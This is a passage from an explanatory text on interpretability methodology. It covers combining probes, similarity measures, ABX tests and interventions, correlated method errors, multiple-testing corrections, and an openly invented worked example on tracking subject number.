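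Neither a probe nor a similarity score could have revealed that difference, because both describe the activations without changing them. Interventions can also detect a property that influences the output but accounts for too little variance to affect RSA. The results of an intervention apply only to the layer, inputs and behaviour tested.

An intervention is more convincing when it produces a specific predicted change than when it only damages performance. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes such a test for models that control robots. The researcher edits the activations so that they represent a mug as higher than it really is, then checks whether the robot moves correctly for a mug at that height.

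## Combining several methods in one study

A probe can memorise its labels, a similarity score can miss a property that accounts for little variance, and an intervention can miss a property that the network stores twice. The 2020 speech study therefore recommended using more than one method. The argument has three steps:

1. Every method sometimes gives a wrong answer.
2. Different methods tend to go wrong in different cases.
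3. Two methods are therefore less likely to be wrong together than either is alone, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one result.

The first premise is well established. The second holds for only some pairs of methods, and the strength of the conclusion depends on whether it holds.

### How much a second method adds

Suppose two methods each report a property that isn't there 10% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both report it falsely is

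P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two methods each have a false positive rate of p = 0.1, the probability that both give a false positive is 1% if their errors are independent and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if their errors correlate at 0.5. In the second case, when one method gives a false positive, the other does too more than half the time.

For example, suppose each method detects a real property 80% of the time, with the same correlation, and the researcher starts out 20% confident in the claim. One positive result raises that confidence to 67%. The table shows the confidence after two positive results.

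| Correlation | Both wrongly positive | Both rightly positive | Confidence after two positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 64% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 72% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 78% | 68% |

When the correlation between two methods is 0.9, the second adds almost nothing. Researchers rarely know this correlation, but they can estimate part of it by applying both methods to the same untrained networks and counting how often a network scores unusually high on both.

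Methods that work in similar ways tend to agree for that reason alone. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking the 768 neurons in a layer by their relevance to a grammatical property. The two rankings that overlapped most were usually the one based on a linear probe's weights and the one based on differences between average activations. Both rank neurons by how well they separate the classes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with the third method, which models each neuron's values as a bell curve.

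### Four metrics for speech codes

In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) compared four metrics on networks that turn speech into discrete codes. A layer in such a network has a list of prototype vectors, called a codebook, and replaces each activation vector with the number of the nearest prototype. This turns a recording into a string of codes, which earlier researchers had likened to phonemes or words.

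Higy and colleagues trained one network to reconstruct audio, using about 15 hours of speech. Their other network resembled the speech–image network of 2020, with the code layer after its first, second or third recurrent layer. They tried six codebook sizes from 32 to 1,024 and trained every version from three seeds, for a total of 72 networks. They used untrained versions as baselines.

| Metric | What it measures | Stimuli |
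|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | accuracy at predicting the phoneme from the code at each time step | whole captions |
| Normalised mutual information (NMI) | 2I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)), where X is the code and Y the phoneme | whole captions |
| RSA | correlation between the edit distances of code strings and those of phoneme strings | whole captions |
| ABX | whether two recordings of the same sounds have closer codes than recordings of different sounds | clips of three phonemes |

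In an ABX test, A and X might be two recordings of "beg" and B a recording of "bag". The error is 0 if X is closer to A, 1 if it is closer to B and ½ if the distances are equal.

The metrics favoured different codebooks:

| Metric | Speech–image network | Reconstruction network |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and NMI | larger codebooks score higher; codes after the third layer score lowest | size makes little difference |
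| RSA | medium sizes do best after the first layer; the third layer is about as good as the second | smaller codebooks score higher |
| ABX | smaller codebooks tend to do better, but the effect is weak and varies by layer | smaller codebooks score higher; the largest are close to the untrained baseline |

Higy and colleagues then looked for the cause of each difference. The probe and NMI results had a correlation near 1, almost by construction. A linear probe given a single code can at best learn how often each phoneme occurs with that code, and NMI is calculated from the same frequencies.

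RSA probably gave different results from the probe because the codes also carried information about the speaker. For example, the network might use code 17 for one speaker's "b" and code 803 for another's. A probe can learn that both mean "b", but RSA treats them as different symbols. Results from a separate classifier supported this explanation. The classifier identified speakers most accurately from the codes after the first layer, especially with large codebooks, where RSA scored lower than the probe results would suggest.

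ABX and RSA differed in both their calculation and the length of their stimuli. To separate these effects, the researchers recalculated RSA on the three-phoneme clips, which raised its correlation with ABX from 0.16 to 0.93 for the speech–image network. The original disagreement might still have arisen because the clips lacked context, since the network had learned from whole sentences. The researchers therefore ran whole captions through the network and cut out the codes for each clip afterwards. ABX scores from these codes correlated only 0.14 with RSA on whole captions, so missing context did not explain the disagreement.

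Short strings are a problem because they often share few codes when the codebook is large. If two speakers' versions of "beg" become (17, 240, 511) and (803, 96, 700), their distance is the maximum, even if a probe could identify all six sounds. If "bag" shares no code with X either, the test ends in a tie. The reconstruction network did not have this problem. Its RSA scores correlated with ABX at 0.93 on whole captions and 0.92 on clips, perhaps because its codes depend on only a short stretch of sound.

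The stimulus-length explanation has better evidence than the speaker explanation, because the disagreement disappeared when the researchers changed the stimuli. They did not remove the speaker information, but they suggest testing the speaker explanation on hand-made representations. Averaging the four metrics would have counted the probe's result twice and hidden both the fault in the short clips and the modest match with phonemes, for which the highest RSA scores were only about 0.3.

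### Finding out why methods disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Median rank correlations between such methods can be below 0.5. The procedure is to check that the methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then compare their baselines and definitions, then measure each method's approximation error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. For representations, the equivalent is to check that both methods used the same layer, inputs and scope, estimate the noise in each score, and then remove the remaining differences one at a time.

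Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by how well the probe that produced it performs on the top-ranked ones, so the result depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired each method's ranking with both a linear probe and a bell-curve probe, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of them, one probe did better with a random or deliberately reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The bell-curve probe was generally more accurate but also memorised more. Its ranking was best for small sets of neurons, while the linear probe's was better for large ones. When the researchers changed the activations, the ranking that used no probe was the best at picking neurons that affected the model's output.

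### Objections to using several methods

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods measure different things and should not be expected to agree, but argues that this makes a general claim based on one method harder to defend. It also rejects combining the results into one score, because when one method finds a model stable and another finds it unstable, the combined score doesn't show which result to act on. A better approach is to choose a claim that predicts a result for each method. For example, high probe accuracy with a low RSA score is consistent with the claim that phonemes are decodable, but not with the claim that they dominate the representation.

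Using more methods also gives a researcher more chances to find a favourable result. When there is no real effect, four independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 18.5% of the time. A researcher who requires every test to pass does not need to correct for this, because a false claim must still pass at least one test that has only a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. However, this rule lowers sensitivity, because two independent tests that each detect a real effect 80% of the time will both detect it only 64% of the time.

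If a significant result on any one test is enough to support the claim, the p-values need correcting for multiple testing. The Holm method sorts them and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one is above its threshold. With p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three pass. The Bonferroni method uses 0.017 for every test, so only the first passes.

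Neither remedy works if the researcher chooses the rule after seeing the results. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) fixed the rule first. The study gave the language model Gemma-4-31B small puzzles with two branching paths and tested whether a probe could identify, from the model's activations, a state on the path it did not choose. Sion froze the probe and required it to beat four baselines, then opened the sealed test data once. The probe beat only one baseline. It identified the state in both versions of a puzzle 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a predictor that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

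This failure did not show that the information was missing, because later checks found that the probe could barely identify states printed in the prompt. Sion's redesigned study therefore included positive controls, which are properties that a working probe should find. The new probe had to identify the first state on the chosen path with at least 80% accuracy. It scored 40% at first, and 89% with more data and a different layer. Its result for the unchosen path, 52% against a chance level of 50%, became informative about the activations at that layer only after it passed this control.

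Correlated errors also nearly spoiled the redesign. The original rule assumed that guessing would get both versions of a puzzle right 25% of the time. In a simulation where the two guesses were always opposite, guessing got both right 50% of the time, and the rule produced a false positive every time. Sion corrected the rule before collecting the data.

Methods applied to the same data share its faults, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If plural subjects happen to occur in longer sentences, a probe and a similarity score can both reflect length rather than number. Changing the probe does not remove this confound. *Refit the Probe* repeated one analysis with a nonlinear probe, and the score barely changed, from 0.961 to 0.969. The result therefore did not depend on the probe being linear, but any fault in the labels would have affected both scores. Fixing such faults requires changing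 the data, by using different stimuli for each method and adding controls that break the link between the property and likely confounds such as length.

### A worked example

The study below is invented, including all its numbers. It tests whether a small language model has learned to track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

The claim is that training leads the model's layers to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the last word before the verb, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". The claim covers only that token. The probe's training sentences contain every combination of singular and plural nouns equally often, but in the test sentences the two nouns always differ in number. A classifier that counts plural endings therefore scores 50% on the test sentences, and one that copies the number of the nearest noun scores 0%.

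The first method is a linear probe. The second is an ABX test on a separate set of sentences, where A is "The keys to the cabinet", B is "The key to the cabinet", and X is a sentence with other nouns, such as "The dogs near the tree". Like RSA, the ABX test involves no training and can't filter out irrelevant activations.

The researcher uses ten training runs of the model, because training extra probes on one run wouldn't measure how much runs vary. The researcher uses one run as a pilot to choose the layer (layer 6) and the probe's settings, and the other nine for the test. For each of the nine, the researcher builds 20 networks for comparison, with random blocks and that run's trained embeddings. Fully random networks would be too easy to beat, because the test nouns do not occur in the probe's training data and random embeddings give "dogs" and "keys" nothing in common.

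*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three controls against surface cues: holding out words, paraphrasing the test items, and building items in which a suspected cue no longer matches the label. The study uses all three and also trains a classifier on short strings of characters from the text, a control used in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. As a positive control, the probe must identify the number of the nearest noun with at least 95% accuracy.

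Before testing the nine runs, the researcher writes down that the claim succeeds if the 95% intervals for both methods' learning effects lie entirely above 5 points. The researcher will apply a Holm correction to tests of other layers and label any other analysis exploratory in the report.

| Test at layer 6 | Trained | Random blocks | Learning effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 89% | 58% | 31 ± 1.8 |
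| Probe, paraphrased sentences | 84% | 56% | 28 ± 2.4 |
| ABX | 71% | 53% | 18 ± 3.5 |
| Character strings, no network | 51% | – | – |

The intervals come from the variation between the nine runs. The probe's learning effects have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which gives an interval of ±1.8 points. The probe passes its positive control at 98%, and both methods meet the rule.

The researcher uses the 180 random networks to check whether the two methods tend to err together. She lists the 18 highest scorers on each method. If the errors were independent, about 2 networks would appear on both lists. The actual number is 4, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. Agreement between these methods is therefore good evidence that a result is not an error, at least not one that comes from random weights.

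In layer 11 the probe scores 85%, but ABX scores 42%, which is below chance. The researcher suspects that the nearest noun now affects the activations more than the subject does. If so, ABX should do well when X's two nouns are both singular or both plural. It scores 83% on those sentences, which fits the explanation. The subject's number is still decodable in layer 11, but the nearest noun has more influence on which sentences have similar activations.

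To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher takes a singular and a plural sentence with activations h₁ and h₂ and swaps only the part along the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1:

h₁′ = h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁) · w)w

The swap changes the model's choice between "is" and "are" in 41% of sentences, compared with 3% for random directions along which the activations vary as much. It changes the tense of the verb in 2%. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and control behaviours, which here is 41/43, or 0.95.

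The report could then state: "In nine training runs, a linear probe decoded subject number at layer 6 before the verb, scoring 31 points higher than in networks with random blocks. An ABX test gave a consistent result. Swapping the probe's direction changed the verb's number in 41% of sentences. We tested one model size, on English sentences with one intervening noun." The report should not call this "the" number direction, because other directions in the model may work equally well.

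### Published reporting advice

Such wording matters because papers often claim more than their methods support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and ranked both methods and claims on three levels: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The wording of 53.5% of claims could suggest a higher level than the method supported. Making allowances for conventional phrases reduced this to 47%.

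These figures are rough. A language model did the main classification, and when seven models repeated it, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The result also depends heavily on how words such as "encodes" are classified. The study's coding rules put "encodes" at the highest level, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. Joshi and colleagues warn that the audit measures how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

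Their checklist has seven items, and two other recent sources give comparable lists. The table compares them with the steps of the worked study.

| Step | Barez and colleagues' six standards | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Joshi and colleagues' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say exactly what the study measures | separate encoding from use | yes | yes |
| Compare with untrained networks | advised elsewhere in the survey | yes | no |
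| Control for what the probe learns | control tasks and simple probes | shuffled labels and other controls | list untested alternatives |
| Vary the seed | yes | yes | yes |
| Intervene before claiming use | yes | say whether the claim is causal | yes |
| Use a second method with different assumptions | no | no | no |
| Fix the rule for success in advance | no | no | no |

The last two rows are the main difference. Adding a second method takes little extra work once the activations are stored, and writing down the rule takes almost none. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls for an analysis of whether the evidence singles out one explanation, which the worked study covers only in its final caveat. When the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

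*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends trying a method first on networks whose mechanism is known because researchers compiled them from a program. This is a stronger positive control than the one in the worked study because it tests whether a method finds the right mechanism, not only a readable property. For circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests repeating the analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling a circuit stable if the average overlap between results exceeds 0.8. Overlap is the number of parts two results share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share at least 89 to exceed the threshold, which the paper calls tentative.

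A study can follow a good plan and still report its results inaccurately. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated check of a circuit study that had completed all five steps of its plan. According to the write-up, the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but in the study's own verification the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the baseline.
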